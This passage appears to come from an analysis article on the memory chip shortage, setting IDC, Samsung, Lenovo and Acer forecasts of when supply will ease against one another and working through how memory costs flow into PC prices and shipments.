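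IDC's December forecast gives a date about a year later. The firm expects some relief in the second half of 2028, when Samsung, SK hynix, Micron and Chinese makers such as CXMT expand production. IDC doesn't sell memory or PCs, but it does sell research to companies that make them.

Samsung, the largest memory maker, expects supply to stay tight through 2028, which is close to IDC's view. Samsung benefits when customers believe this, because it makes them more willing to sign long-term agreements and accept higher prices. The forecast could still be right, and Samsung knows more than any outsider about how much memory its factories will produce.

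Lenovo has given the gloomiest warning, that prices could stay high beyond 2030. It has just raised its own prices, so it has an interest in persuading customers that waiting won't help. But its warning and Acer's forecast could both be right, because prices could peak in 2027, fall a little, and still be far above their 2025 level in 2031.

Acer and IDC disagree on when PC prices will start to fall. Chen suggested that prices would peak in mid-2027, while IDC expects no fall until the second half of 2028. IDC's forecast of a 15.7% rise in 2027 doesn't rule out a peak that year, because it compares the averages for two whole years and prices had already climbed steeply by late 2026. If prices in late 2025 were close to that year's average, the 2027 average would be only about 5% above the level in the fourth quarter of 2026, and prices could reach that average even if they peaked mid-year.

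IDC has pushed back its forecast for when the shortage will ease. In June it expected no meaningful relief before the end of 2027. In July it expected the shortage to last until early 2028, according to Digital Citizen's *Global PC shipments fall 4.9 percent as memory shortages push prices higher*. By December, Hunt was reporting that the shortage would not ease until late 2028. Expected relief was at least as far away in December as in June, which is a good reason not to rely on the latest date.

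### More memory does not mean cheap PCs

Extra memory supply has to pass through several stages before it lowers laptop prices. Memory makers first have to produce more chips, and IDC expects much of the new output in 2028 to go to AI and server customers, who pay more. Suppose the industry makes 100 units of memory and AI customers take 50. If output grows to 120 and AI customers take 15 of the 20 extra units, total supply grows by 20%, but supply for PCs, phones and other products grows by only 10%, from 50 units to 55.

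The extra memory may then only slow the price rises. If PC and phone makers want 60 units and can get 55 instead of 50, the shortage has eased, but suppliers still have no need to cut prices. Contract prices normally start to fall once suppliers have to compete for customers again.

When memory prices fall, PC prices will fall by a smaller percentage. Memory and storage make up about 40% of HP's parts cost, so a 10% drop in their price would make a typical HP computer only about 4% cheaper to build. HP's figures imply that these parts cost three to four times as much as a year earlier. Their price would have to fall by roughly 70% to return the total parts cost to its earlier level.

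According to Brecher, IDC forecasts that PC prices will fall by only a few per cent in the second half of 2028. By its figures, the average price in 2027 will be a little over 40% above the 2025 level. A PC that cost $900 in 2025 would then cost about $1,280 in 2027, and a 5% fall would bring it down to about $1,215. In March, IDC's Jitesh Ubrani said that prices were unlikely to return to their 2025 level and that demand would be weaker in the long term as a result.

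Sales would recover slowly too. Growth of 4.0% in 2028 would bring shipments to about 236 million, a fifth fewer than in 2025.

PC buyers may still find discounts before memory supply improves. Shops had so much stock in October that Ubrani thought promotions could give shoppers some short-term relief, though prices would stay well above those of a year before. These discounts depend partly on PCs that contain memory and SSDs bought before the steepest price rises. Brecher reports that IDC expects PC makers to have used up those cheaper parts by the end of 2027 and therefore sees little chance of attractive offers that Christmas.
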